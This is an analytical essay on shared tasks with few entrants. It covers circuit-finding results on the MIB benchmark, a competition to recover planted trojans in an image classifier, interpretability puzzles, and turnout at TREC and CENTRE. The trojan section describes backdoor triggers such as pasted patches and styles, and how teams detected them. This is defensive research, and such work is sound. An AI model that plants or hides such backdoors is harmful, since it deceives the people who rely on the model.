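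The competitions below ask teams to find circuits or trojans. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for most of its performance on a particular task. A trojan is a fault that somebody plants in a network. The network behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input, and then it gives the wrong answer that person chose. Organizers who plant a trojan know its trigger, so they can check whether a team has found it. Circuits usually have no answer key, so organizers have to score them indirectly.

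### Who entered BlackboxNLP 2025

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on the inner workings of language models, based its 2025 shared task on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had introduced the benchmark in *MIB* a few months earlier because researchers were testing new methods with ad hoc measures, which made it hard to tell whether the methods were improving.

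Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that four teams submitted ten methods. Three teams submitted eight methods to the track on finding circuits, and one team submitted two to the track on finding causal variables.

The teams came from even fewer research groups. Both the causal variable team and one of the circuit teams came from LMU Munich, and they had nine authors each, eight of whom were on both teams. Another circuit team came from the Technion in Israel. Two of its seven authors, Arad and Belinkov, also organized the task, and four had helped create MIB. The remaining team came from the Polytechnic University of Milan.

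The ten methods therefore came from three groups, two of which included no organizers. If runs from the same group correlate at r = 0.8, the ten methods are equivalent to about 3.5 independent entries.

### How MIB scores a circuit

One of MIB's tasks is indirect object identification. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, the scoring program runs the model on a counterfactual input, a changed version of the sentence with a different answer. It then runs the model on the original sentence, but replaces the signals outside the circuit with those from the changed sentence. If the circuit is sufficient for the task, the model should still continue with "Mary".

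The program measures this preference, m, as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. It then calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 3 points, and replacing every signal changes that to −1. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2 points has a faithfulness of 3/4, or 0.75. A circuit that prefers it by 5 points has a faithfulness of 1.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because the circuit leaves out parts of the model that reduce the preference for "Mary".

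MIB tests circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections upwards, and summarizes the results in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and overshooting the full model earns extra credit.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best, and overshooting counts as an error.

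Mueller and colleagues recommend the CPR measure for finding the parts of a model that help it do a task, and the CMD measure for explaining everything the model does on that task, including what hurts its performance.

Both measures depend mostly on large circuits. MIB tests circuits with 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of a model's connections and joins their faithfulness values with straight lines. As a result, the circuit with half of the connections gets 40 percent of the weight, the full model gets 25 percent, and all the circuits with at most 5 percent of the connections together get about 7 percent. The full model's faithfulness is always 1, so a method whose smaller circuits recovered nothing would still score 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. Random circuits get the same scores on GPT-2, the smallest of MIB's four models.

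MIB also includes one small model that its creators trained to use a known circuit. For this model, they could calculate how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Exact patching, which tests each connection separately, was among the best methods on GPT-2 but scored only 0.28 on this check, well below the 0.44 of random guessing. Mueller and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on some models because it was practical to run on only a few examples. Still, the result suggests that a high CPR doesn't guarantee the right circuit. None of the shared task's entries has a score for the model with the known circuit.

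### The circuit results, cell by cell

Arad and colleagues write that all submissions performed especially well, with scores better than or comparable to "even the strongest baselines". Their tables cover eleven combinations of model and task. The following one compares the best baseline with the best entry in each:

| Model and task | CPR: baseline | CPR: entry | CMD: baseline | CMD: entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
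| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.30 | 2.43 (LMU) | 0.03 | 0.02 (all three teams) |
| Qwen, indirect object | 1.63 | 1.88 (LMU) | 0.01 | 0.01 (Technion) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 1.16 | 1.19 (LMU) | 0.05 | 0.04 (LMU) |
| Gemma, indirect object | 3.20 | 3.01 (Technion) | 0.03 | 0.04 (Technion) |
| Llama, indirect object | 2.08 | 2.39 (Technion) | 0.01 | 0.01 (Technion) |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.99 | 1.04 (Technion) | 0.00 | 0.01 (Technion) |
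| Gemma, multiple choice | 1.71 | 1.70 (Technion) | 0.06 | 0.07 (Technion) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 1.87 | 1.22 (Technion) | 0.09 | 0.45 (Technion) |
| Gemma, easy science questions | 1.70 | 1.63 (Technion) | 0.04 | 0.03 (Technion) |
| Llama, easy science questions | 1.04 | – | 0.11 | – |
| Llama, hard science questions | 0.98 | – | 0.18 | – |

Nine combinations received entries, which gives 18 comparisons over the two measures. The best entry beat the best baseline in eight, tied in two and lost in eight. The best of several baselines is hard to beat, but the entries also had several attempts at some combinations. An even record against existing methods is much weaker than the overview's summary suggests.

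Only the first three combinations had entries from all three teams. The Technion team was the only entrant in six others, and nobody entered the last two. Any ranking of the teams therefore depends on two models and two tasks. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in the LMU circuit paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, that their three combinations were the mandatory ones.

The Milan team's entry is the clearest exception to the claim that all submissions did well. On Qwen, it scored 0.57 on CMD for indirect objects and 0.54 for multiple choice, while the best baselines scored 0.01 and 0.05. Random circuits score 0.72 and 0.73. (The overview prints the 0.54 under Llama's arithmetic, but the team's own paper has it under Qwen's multiple choice.)

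The same method did very well on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. It follows whole paths through the network, from input to output, instead of scoring single connections. In *IPE* (2025), Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues write that it "underperforms on larger models". They suggest that because Qwen has more layers than GPT-2, and therefore many more paths, the search may have stopped after finding too few of them. If they are right, a longer search might fix the problem, and the poor scores reflect the limited search more than the idea behind the method.

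#### Which test set the baselines used

According to the overview, all its scores come from the private test set, which only the organizers can see. But its scores for EAP-IG-inputs, the strongest baseline overall, match Mondorf and colleagues' scores for the public test set. On CPR, both papers report 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 for the three mandatory combinations, while Mondorf and colleagues report 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 for the private set. One of the two papers has presumably mislabelled its figures.

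The difference is small, but many of the leads are small too. The Technion entry scored 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04 on these three combinations. It beats the overview's baseline scores on two of the three, but it ties Mondorf and colleagues' private-set scores on one and loses to them on the other two.

A larger discrepancy appears between the overview and the Technion team's own paper. On GPT-2, the overview reports 1.85 for the baseline method and 1.89 for the team's entry, while the team's paper reports 2.49 and 2.51. Both scores rise by about the same amount, so the circuits were probably scored differently in the two papers. The baseline's gap of 0.64 is bigger than the LMU team's lead over EAP-IG-inputs in the overview, so comparing scores from different papers is unreliable, even when the papers use the same benchmark.

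### Whether ensembling works

Arad and colleagues conclude that "ensembling methods are quite effective for circuit discovery". An ensemble combines the results of several methods. The LMU team's ensemble had the highest CPR in all three combinations the team entered. But no other team tried ensembling, so readers can't use the results table to separate its effect from that of the team's skill and effort.

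The team's own runs allow a better comparison. It submitted three versions, and Mondorf and colleagues report these CPR scores on the private test set:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three standard methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning with a head start | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
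| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

The simplest test of ensembling is to average the scores that three standard methods give each connection. This raised CPR in two cases but lowered it so much in the third that the overall average didn't change. It also made the average CMD slightly worse.

Most of the gain on GPT-2 came with edge pruning, a slower method that trains the model to switch off unneeded connections. The team started it from the scores of EAP-IG-inputs, trained it for 1,000 steps, and tuned its settings separately for each combination. They call this a sequential ensemble, but it also uses more compute and more tuning. Without a run of edge pruning from an ordinary start, nobody can tell how much starting from those scores helped.

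Averaging all four methods improved on edge pruning in every case, by 0.06, 0.17 and 0.03. That is some evidence for ensembling, though the last gain is on a test of only 50 questions. On CMD, the same ensemble and EAP-IG-inputs tied at an average of 0.03, although Mondorf and colleagues, who reported both figures, describe the ensemble's score as the lowest on the leaderboard.

Averaging these particular methods also may not help much. The three standard ones all estimate the effect of changing a single connection, so they may share errors that averaging would not remove. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. Some of the model's parts copy the right name into the answer, and others act as backups that take over if the first group fails. When researchers disable only the main group, the backups hide the damage, so the main group gets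 an importance score of 0.14 and the backups get 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept other parts from compensating, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups.

### Filtering unstable connections

The overview's other recommendation for finding circuits is to filter out connections whose contribution is unstable. It comes from the Technion entry, which Nikankin, Arad and colleagues describe in their own *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper (2025). They kept the baseline's importance scores and changed how to build a circuit from them, in three ways:

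- They recalculated the scores on random resamples of the data and dropped connections that weren't consistently helpful or harmful. On two of the combinations, between 6 and 9 percent of connections had changed sign from sample to sample.
- They reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with positive scores, and chose the rest by size alone.
- They replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds connections layer by layer, with an optimization program that looks for the best set overall.

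Arad and colleagues suggest that filtering may make a circuit behave more like the whole model, which is what CMD measures. But Nikankin and colleagues didn't use the filter in the combination they chose for CMD. In their tests on validation data, filtering alone made CMD worse in four of six cases, and CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen on the indirect object task. Filtering alone improved CPR in all six cases, which would happen one time in 64 if filtering made no difference. The evidence therefore favors using the filter for CPR and leaving it out for CMD.

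On the public test data, the methods the team finally chose beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases on each measure. If each case were a coin flip, four or more wins would occur about a third of the time. The average CMD was slightly worse than the baseline's, at 0.077 against 0.075, because the one large difference favored the baseline. Nikankin and colleagues themselves call the gains from the optimization program modest.

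These comparisons are ablations by a single team, but they are still more useful than the shared task's ranking. They also show that the organizers' involvement didn't give the team an easy win, even though four of its members had helped create the benchmark.

### Causal variables and mappings that learn too much

The causal variable track tests whether a model uses a particular intermediate quantity. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one because 7 and 5 make more than 9. A researcher might guess that a language model also stores a "carry" and propose where it does so.

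To test this, the scoring program runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the proposed carry with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the guess is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that change the output as predicted.

The carry may be spread over many numbers inside the model, so a method first has to learn a mapping that gathers it in one place. The strongest baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for suitable directions with a linear mapping. The LMU team extended DAS with two nonlinear versions, which Arad and colleagues call orthogonal and nonlinear. These are the average scores across the model's layers:

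| Model and variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Llama, country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama, language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama, carry in addition | 54 | 53 | – |
| Llama, answer in multiple choice | 94 | – | 95 |
| Llama, position of the answer | 77 | – | 81 |
| Qwen, answer in multiple choice | 86 | 90 | 89 |
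| Qwen, position of the answer | 78 | 78 | 81 |

The gains are large on facts about cities, at 8 to 12 points. They are much smaller on multiple choice, where the private test again has only 50 questions, and the one attempt at arithmetic lost a point. The large gains all come from one dataset and one model, although the overview describes significant gains "across tasks and models". The city results also need a margin of error for the choice of test data, because DAS itself scored 3 to 6 points lower on these three variables in the original benchmark paper.

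Arad and colleagues also give a more serious warning, unrelated to turnout, that a very flexible mapping might find a variable the model doesn't have. Suppose a model stores the digits 7 and 5 but never computes a carry. Training could produce a mapping that adds the digits and computes the carry itself. Swaps made through that mapping might then change the output as predicted and earn a high score, even though the model uses some other method.

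The less flexible of the two nonlinear versions did about as well as the other. This is mildly reassuring, because a mapping that was creating variables rather than finding them would probably benefit from more flexibility. A better check would be to train the same mapping on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If it scored well there too, its success on the real model would mean little. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls of this kind. They would still be needed if many more teams took part, since every team could get a high score in the same misleading way.

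### New entries and new measures in 2026

MIB's leaderboard stayed open, and later results have overtaken those of the shared task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that its method, MAttr, was first on the official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6. In the 2025 overview, EAP-IG-inputs averages about 1.6 on CPR across the eleven combinations. The shared task was therefore a poor guide to how high scores could go. Ensembling may still have been a good idea, since nobody has reported an ensemble that includes MAttr.

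It is also unclear how much better the new circuits are. The full model contributes a fixed 0.25 to CPR, so an average CPR of 5.6 means that the partial circuits have an average faithfulness of about 7, which means they favour the right answer about seven times as strongly as the model they are meant to explain. Such circuits are a success if the aim is to find the parts that help with a task, but they are a strange description of the original model.

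Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that MAttr's circuits greatly overshoot the full model on GPT-2's indirect object task. They compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns what groups of parts matter together. On MIB's public test data, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr on CMD and on two new measures, kill and net. Kill measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit is removed, and net subtracts the damage that the removal does to other tasks.

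JuntaLearner's wins on kill and net are less impressive than they look, because its inventors also designed those measures. The win on CMD doesn't have this problem, since Mueller and colleagues chose CMD before either method existed. Arad and colleagues noted in 2025 that CPR and CMD disagree, and wrote that the best method depends on the metric. That disagreement has thus become more important as scores have risen.

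Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticize both of MIB's measures, CPR and CMD, for giving circuits with 1 or 2 percent of a model's parts no more weight than circuits with 50 or 51 percent. They propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight. On one Qwen task, this reverses the ranking of two methods, placing one that recovers the behaviour early above one that overshoots late.

Other researchers use MIB without treating the shared task's results as the state of the art. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new way of scoring connections on Llama and compares it with existing methods, using their scores from the original benchmark paper. It averages its results over three random seeds, a precaution missing from the 2025 results table.

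The workshop has moved towards checking earlier results. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability. For the accompanying Reproducibility Challenge, the workshop invited participants to take a published result and try stronger baselines, remove parts of the method, or test it on other models and tasks. It explicitly welcomed negative results and noted that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A challenge like this could be useful with very few entrants, because one careful ablation can settle a question that a ranking of three teams leaves open.

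### Finding trojans in an image classifier

The 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition, part of a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), had something that MIB mostly lacks, a known right answer. The organizers had planted 16 trojans in a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier. There were three kinds of trigger:

- A patch is a small picture pasted into the image. With a smiley emoji in the picture, for example, the network answered "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time.
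- A style changes the look of the whole image, for instance by giving it the texture of wood grain or elephant skin.
- A natural feature is an ordinary object in the scene. A fork made the network see a cicada, though only 31 percent of the time.

The main challenge was to help people recognize twelve of these triggers. For each trojan, an entry supplied ten machine-made images or captions. The organizers showed them to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The previous record was 49 percent, set by showing people the output of nine existing tools together.

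*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) presents four entries. The entry from Yun's team set a new record. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the others came from Moore's team, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow, in that order.

With 100 people, the success rate for a single trojan has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the test measures fairly precisely how well an entry conveyed that trojan. But there are only twelve trojans, four of each kind. If an entry's success rate varied between trojans with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over a new set of twelve would have a standard error of about 9 points, and asking another thousand people wouldn't reduce it.

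The task was also easier than real debugging in two ways. It supplied a list of eight possible causes, which someone looking for an unknown fault would not have. The twelve triggers were also public, so a team could adjust its method until the pictures resembled the answers. The rules required code that reproduced the pictures, which prevents faking but not this kind of tuning.

#### Four secret trojans

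A second challenge avoided both problems. The organizers kept four natural-feature trojans secret and told participants only which class each one led to. Participants could use any means they liked, but each had just one guess per trojan and had to submit code and an explanation. Five entries took part:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
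| Nicolson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Nguyen | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |

This is strong evidence that people can find such trojans with current tools. Even if a guesser had a 1 in 10 chance of naming each trigger by luck, which is generous, the chance of naming all four would be 1 in 10,000, and the chance of at least two of five guessers doing so would be about 1 in 10 million. The triggers were also weak, fooling the network only 18 to 40 percent of the time, so they weren't easy to find by accident.

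The same result is very weak evidence about which method is best. If two methods are equally good, each trojan that only one of them finds is equally likely to have been found by either. Even if all four trojans were found by only one method each, a given method would have found all four by luck one time in 16. That is more often than the usual threshold of 1 in 20, so four trojans could never separate two entries. Yun's and Nicolson's perfect scores are also compatible with methods that find only 47 percent of trojans in the long run, since such a method would find all four about one time in 20.

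The two challenges don't rank the methods the same way either. Nicolson's method came third at helping the public, but he tied for first when he used it himself. It produces a list of words instead of pictures, which may be more useful to somebody who can judge which words are suspicious.

Yun's and Nicolson's methods both compared the faulty network with a clean one, which may explain their success. Nicolson looked for concepts that affected the faulty network but not an ordinary network trained on the same kind of images. The report doesn't describe such a comparison for Moore's entry or for Tagade and Rumbelow's. If the comparison made no difference, the two entries that used it would still take the top two of five places one time in ten. This is only weak evidence that it helped, particularly because the pattern was noticed after the results were known. But the possibility matters for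 what the result establishes, because an engineer who suspects a trojan may have no clean network to compare with.

#### The record and the organizers' method

The record-setting entry from Yun's team modified a method the organizers had published. The original method trains an image generator to produce patches that push the network towards the target class. Yun's team retrained the generator and added a step that selects patches using the clean network's predictions.

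The winning entry included the organizers' method, so the result is evidence that the team's additions helped. It is weaker evidence that this family of methods is better than the other three, because Yun's team could start from a method its inventors had already adapted to these trojans. Comparing the old version with the new one is most informative, since they share most of their design. An ablation of the additions by a single team would provide stronger evidence.

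The entrants co-authored the report, because the organizers offered authorship as part of the prize. This probably encouraged good descriptions of the methods, which many shared tasks lack, but it also means the report's praise for the entries isn't an outside assessment.

#### Style trojans

Style triggers remained hard to find with both the new entries and the older tools. Weak trojans can't be the reason, because the four style triggers worked 82 to 100 percent of the time, much more often than the natural features that people did identify.

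Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be bad at showing styles, or that styles may be too hard for untrained people to recognize from such pictures. The competition can't separate these explanations, because the same human judges evaluated every entry in the main challenge. A secret round with style triggers, in which the inventors make their own guesses, would help. If the inventors succeeded, the judges would be the more likely problem.

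Four unsuccessful entries are weak evidence that nobody could do it, and these four weren't very different from each other. Three of them generated images that push the network towards a class, much as several of the older tools did. Casper and colleagues sensibly limit their conclusion to current techniques and these judges. They also propose similar tests for language models, which a separate trojan contest at the same conference covered.

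### Two puzzles that one team solved

In February 2023, before the trojan competition, Stephen Casper posed two puzzles. For each, he had trained a small network on labels from a secret rule, and challengers had to recover the rule by reverse-engineering the network. He wanted a test that researchers couldn't choose for themselves. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he complains that much work in the field uses "cherrypicked models and tasks", and that its successes may therefore be weak evidence about other problems.

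Even a competition with one entrant can remove this kind of selection, because the organizer picks the problem, but entrants still choose whether to take part. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles together. Several other people told Casper that they had got stuck, and an unknown number may have given up without telling him, so the results don't show how often a competent researcher would succeed.

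The first network classified handwritten digits. Its rule compared each picture with a single image and gave the label 1 if the two were very similar or very different, and 0 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had one group of detectors for the image and another for its opposite. They confirmed this by swapping the detectors' signals between pictures that their explanation treated as equivalent. Casper calls their solution a clear win for the field.

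He had revealed the image as a hint, though, and one person found the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside it. Finding the rule therefore doesn't prove that interpretability was needed. The evidence that interpretability worked comes from Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's tests of the mechanism, which wouldn't have counted if entries were scored only on the answer.

The second network was trained to sort pairs of numbers into two classes by a much messier rule, which added and subtracted points according to several inequalities and a remainder. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover the rule, but they explained how the network worked. They argued that nobody could practically read the rule from it, because it had learned to label each pair from its neighbours instead of following the rule's steps. Casper accepted this as a solution, "just with an asterisk".

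The second puzzle was not solved on its original terms, which a table with a single "solved" column would hide. But the explanation is more interesting than the missing answer because, if it is right, this one example refutes the idea that a network trained on a rule must contain a readable version of it. Casper goes further and expects very limited progress from attempts to understand realistic networks thoroughly. He has other reasons for this, including the field's slow progress elsewhere. The puzzle alone would not be enough, because a single one-layer network trained on an unusually awkward rule can't show how often larger networks learn in the same way.

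## What low turnout says about a research field

When only a few teams enter a shared task, people may treat the number itself as a finding about the field. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Few teams entered the task.
2. Researchers enter tasks they care about and can attempt.
3. So few researchers care about the problem or can attempt it, and the field is small or immature.

Apparent low turnout needs checking, because a public leaderboard can understate participation before the deadline. In *Why there are so few people participating in this competition?*, a post on the competition-hosting website CodaLab, lizhongyang (2017) pointed out that a shared task's leaderboard had only four results. Another user replied that most teams weren't used to posting scores before the official ranking, or didn't want to.

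The second premise is plausible, but it implies only that the teams that enter are interested and able. The conclusion requires the converse, that interested and able teams enter. If N groups work on a problem and each enters with probability p, the expected turnout is Np. Four entries could therefore come from a field of five groups in which 80 percent enter, or from a field of forty in which 10 percent do.

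The conclusion also conflates the size of a field with the maturity of its methods. A handful of specialists can have well-tested methods, and hundreds of researchers can work on a problem without agreeing how to measure success.

### Rival explanations

Several other things can keep turnout low, and each should leave traces outside the results table:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
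| Small field | Few registrations, few papers on the problem anywhere, and little later use of the data |
| Costly entry | Many registrations but few submissions, and a rise in turnout once the organizers supply working software or cheaper data |
| Bad timing | A recovery the next year, after the organizers move the dates |
| Little reward | Researchers call the problem important but rarely work on it, except where they can publish the results |
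| Doubts about the test | Many papers on the problem that use other data or other measures |
| Competing venues | The same groups entering a similar task elsewhere |
| Secrecy | Products, patents and company use of the data, but few papers |

None of these signs is conclusive. Some groups may register only to get the data. Citation counts can also mislead. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, notes that some papers introduce a dataset only as a secondary contribution, so other researchers may cite those papers without using the data.

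### How much a count of four can tell

Suppose an observer thinks a small field and costly entry are equally likely explanations for a task's turnout. If the field is small, it has eight groups and each enters with probability 0.5. If entry is costly, the field has forty groups and each enters with probability 0.1. Both explanations predict four entries on average. The probabilities of exactly four are

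small field: C(8,4) × 0.5⁸ = 0.27

costly entry: C(40,4) × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³⁶ = 0.21

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four groups from n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.33. The odds of a small field go from 1 to 1 to 1.33 to 1, and its probability rises from 50 to only 57 percent.

The number of registrations could be much more informative. Suppose at least fifteen groups registered, which would happen 5 percent of the time if the field is small (with students and curious outsiders bringing up the total) and 60 percent of the time if entry is difficult. The odds of a small field become 1.33 × 0.05/0.60, or 0.11, and its probability falls to 10 percent.

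Unlike a low turnout, a high one can settle whether a field is small. If thirty independent teams took part, the field couldn't consist of only eight groups.

### Track histories at TREC

Turnout over several years is better evidence than one count. Soboroff and Awad's table gives these histories:

| Track | Years | Groups each year | Share of all TREC groups, first and last year |
|---|---|---|---|
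| Interactive | 1994–2002 | 3, 11, 2, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6 | 9%, 6% |
| Filtering | 1995–2002 | 4, 7, 10, 12, 14, 15, 19, 21 | 11%, 23% |
| Microblog | 2011–2015 | 58, 36, 20, 23, 16 | 48%, 18% |
| Tasks | 2015–2017 | 5, 4, 2 | 6%, 3% |
| OpenSearch | 2016–2017 | 9, 3 | 12%, 4% |

Filtering systems check each new document in a stream and select those that match a standing interest. Four groups entered TREC's Filtering track in 1995, while 15 entered its Routing track, a longer-established task that also matched new documents to standing interests but required a ranked list instead of a decision on each document. Many groups already at TREC therefore had relevant skills, and the field was larger than the Filtering track's turnout suggested.

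Filtering's later growth from 10 groups to 21 isn't good evidence that it was becoming more popular relative to other problems, because most of the increase matches TREC's overall growth. Filtering's share of TREC's groups reached 20 percent in 1997 and then stayed between 20 and 23 percent. The track ended at its highest turnout, and TREC's main ad hoc task ended in 1999 with 41 groups taking part, so the end of a track doesn't mean that researchers had lost interest.

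The Interactive track, which studied how people search with a system's help, went from 11 groups in 1995 to two in 1996 and nine in 1997. A research community is very unlikely to lose four fifths of its members and regain most of them within two years. A change in the task, its workload or its timetable is a much better explanation, so the 1996 turnout was a very poor measure of the field's size.

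Participation in Microblog, a TREC track on searching social media posts, fell by too much to be chance. The overall fall in TREC participation could explain some of this up to 2013, although Microblog's own losses were a large part of that fall. From 2013 to 2015, TREC grew from 60 groups to 87 while Microblog shrank from 20 to 16. Competition from other tracks is one possible reason, since a new track on clinical decision support opened with 26 groups in 2014 and had 36 the next year. Comparing the two tracks' participant lists would show whether groups moved from Microblog to the new track.

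Groups may also have kept working on microblog search without entering the track. Once a track has produced a test collection, researchers can run experiments on it at any time, and papers using the collection would show whether they did. Soboroff and Awad give no reasons for the decline. Microblog's final turnout of 16 was still above the median for a TREC track, so the decline looks like a collapse mainly because turnout in the first year was unusually high.

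The falls in turnout at OpenSearch and Tasks are much weaker evidence. OpenSearch tested rankings on real users of academic search engines, and Tasks was about working out what a searcher is ultimately trying to do. If each of OpenSearch's twelve entries had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least as uneven as nine and three would happen about 15 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, a spread at least as uneven as Tasks' five, four and two would happen about 65 percent of the time. Turnout may vary less than this because groups that enter once often return, but a few people changing jobs could still explain a loss of three groups in two years.

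Low turnout in a track's first year is a poor predictor of its later turnout. With the DRAGUN count corrected, 27 tracks in the table began with fewer than ten groups and ran again. The next time, turnout rose in 17 of them, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. Ten of the 27 eventually drew at least ten groups. Of the 36 repeated tracks that began with ten or more groups, 19 grew and 17 shrank the next time.

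Some of that difference is regression to the mean. A track with low initial turnout due partly to bad luck will tend to attract more participants next time, and an unusually popular one will tend to attract fewer. The count also leaves out tracks that never ran again, so it makes low initial turnout look a little more promising than it is.

### CENTRE, the reproducibility track

CENTRE drew only one official participant in each of its first four editions. It asked teams to rebuild successful search systems from earlier evaluations, using open-source software, and to share the components they had to write. It ran at TREC, CLEF (a European evaluation series) and NTCIR (a Japanese one). The organizers used "replicating" to mean getting a result again on the same data, and "reproducing" to mean getting it on different data.

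| Edition | Groups registered | Official participants | System or result the team tried to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF 2018 | 17 | 1 (Vienna) | A 2008 system that searched across languages with Wikipedia's help |
| TREC 2018 | Not reported | 1 (Waterloo) | The University of Delaware's 2013 web search |
| NTCIR-14, 2019 | Not reported | 1 (Max Planck Institute) | RMIT University's web search, Delaware's web search, and a neural system of the team's choice |
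| CLEF 2019 | 19 | 1 (Cologne) | A 2017 news search trained on old relevance judgments |

#### What the teams found

At the first CLEF edition, the Vienna team got an average precision of 0.0030, compared with 0.0667 for the original system. *Overview of CENTRE@CLEF 2018* (Ferro, Maistro and colleagues, 2018) reports that the original copy of Wikipedia was no longer available, so the team had to extract articles from old web pages. The team also had to fix a formula that could produce negative word weights.

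The TREC edition offered three targets. Soboroff, Ferro and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2018 CENTRE Track*, report that the Waterloo team tried to reproduce one of them, a pair of Delaware runs that differed in where they looked for related words. Waterloo made three attempts at each run. Its version of Delaware's better run scored higher in only one of the three pairs of attempts, with either the 2013 judgments or an expanded set. The overview first concludes that the reproduction was imperfect but later says, inconsistently, that the rank orders seemed to indicate success.

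A second group, from Padua, submitted after the deadline. It tried to rebuild three runs by Merck, whose paper hadn't specified a stop list. The group tried three lists, and the runs kept their original order with each.

The Max Planck team tested the same Delaware result at NTCIR, on a different set of queries. The NTCIR organizers didn't require a team to match the original scores. They compared improvements instead, using

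effect ratio = average improvement in the new experiment / average improvement in the original

A ratio of 1 means the improvement is as large as in the original, and 0 or less means it has disappeared. *Overview of the NTCIR-14 CENTRE Task* (Sakai, Ferro and colleagues, 2019) reports a ratio of 0.78 for the Delaware result on the measure nDCG@10. It rose to 1.06 after assessors judged another 2,553 results, because scores based on the old pool had been too low for the new runs. The team's replication of RMIT's result gave a ratio of 0.63.

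One team largely failed to recover Delaware's improvement and another recovered it clearly, although both used the Anserini search software. With one entry in each task, it is hard to tell whether the queries, the judgments or the teams' choices caused the difference. But each attempt tested a specific published claim, so even a single entry was informative.

At CLEF 2019, the Cologne team couldn't attempt one target because it lacked access to a paid dataset. Its first submission for another covered only 33 of 50 topics because the original paper didn't clearly explain how to handle the rest. After the inventors explained, the team submitted a complete version. Its scores were lower than the originals, but the improvement of one run over the other was almost the same, at 0.057 against 0.056 in average precision.

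#### Why so few groups took part

*CENTRE@CLEF2019* (Ferro, Fuhr and colleagues, 2019), like the previous year's overview, takes the low turnout as a sign that researchers are overlooking reproducibility. But it also cites a survey in which researchers were very positive about reproducibility. The obstacles it lists are the effort involved, a lack of rewards, barriers for inexperienced groups, and researchers' optimistic belief that their own work is already reproducible.

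The registrations suggest that CENTRE's low turnout wasn't simply due to a lack of interest. Its two CLEF editions had 36 registrations and two submitting teams, or one in 18. In SemEval's 2025 narrative task, about one in five registered teams submitted. At that rate, CENTRE would have had about seven submitting teams.

The difficulty of the work explains part of the low turnout, but the organizers had already tried to make it easier. After the Vienna team had trouble with missing resources, the organizers chose more recent targets for 2019, and still only one team submitted. One part of the NTCIR task let teams reproduce any result they liked, and only the Max Planck team did so.

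Lack of reward probably explains much of the low turnout. Soboroff and colleagues write that reproducing experiments is hard "but not very publishable". ECIR, a European conference on search, opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2015 and accepted three or four a year, so some researchers evidently did this work when it could lead to a conference paper. But they could also choose their own topics and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

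The only NTCIR participant, Yates, gave a similar explanation in *MPII at the NTCIR-14 CENTRE Task*. He said he took part because reproducibility is important and because he already had implementations available. He called for incentives both to reproduce results and to make them reproducible. If even a willing entrant needed existing implementations, groups without them had much less reason to take part.

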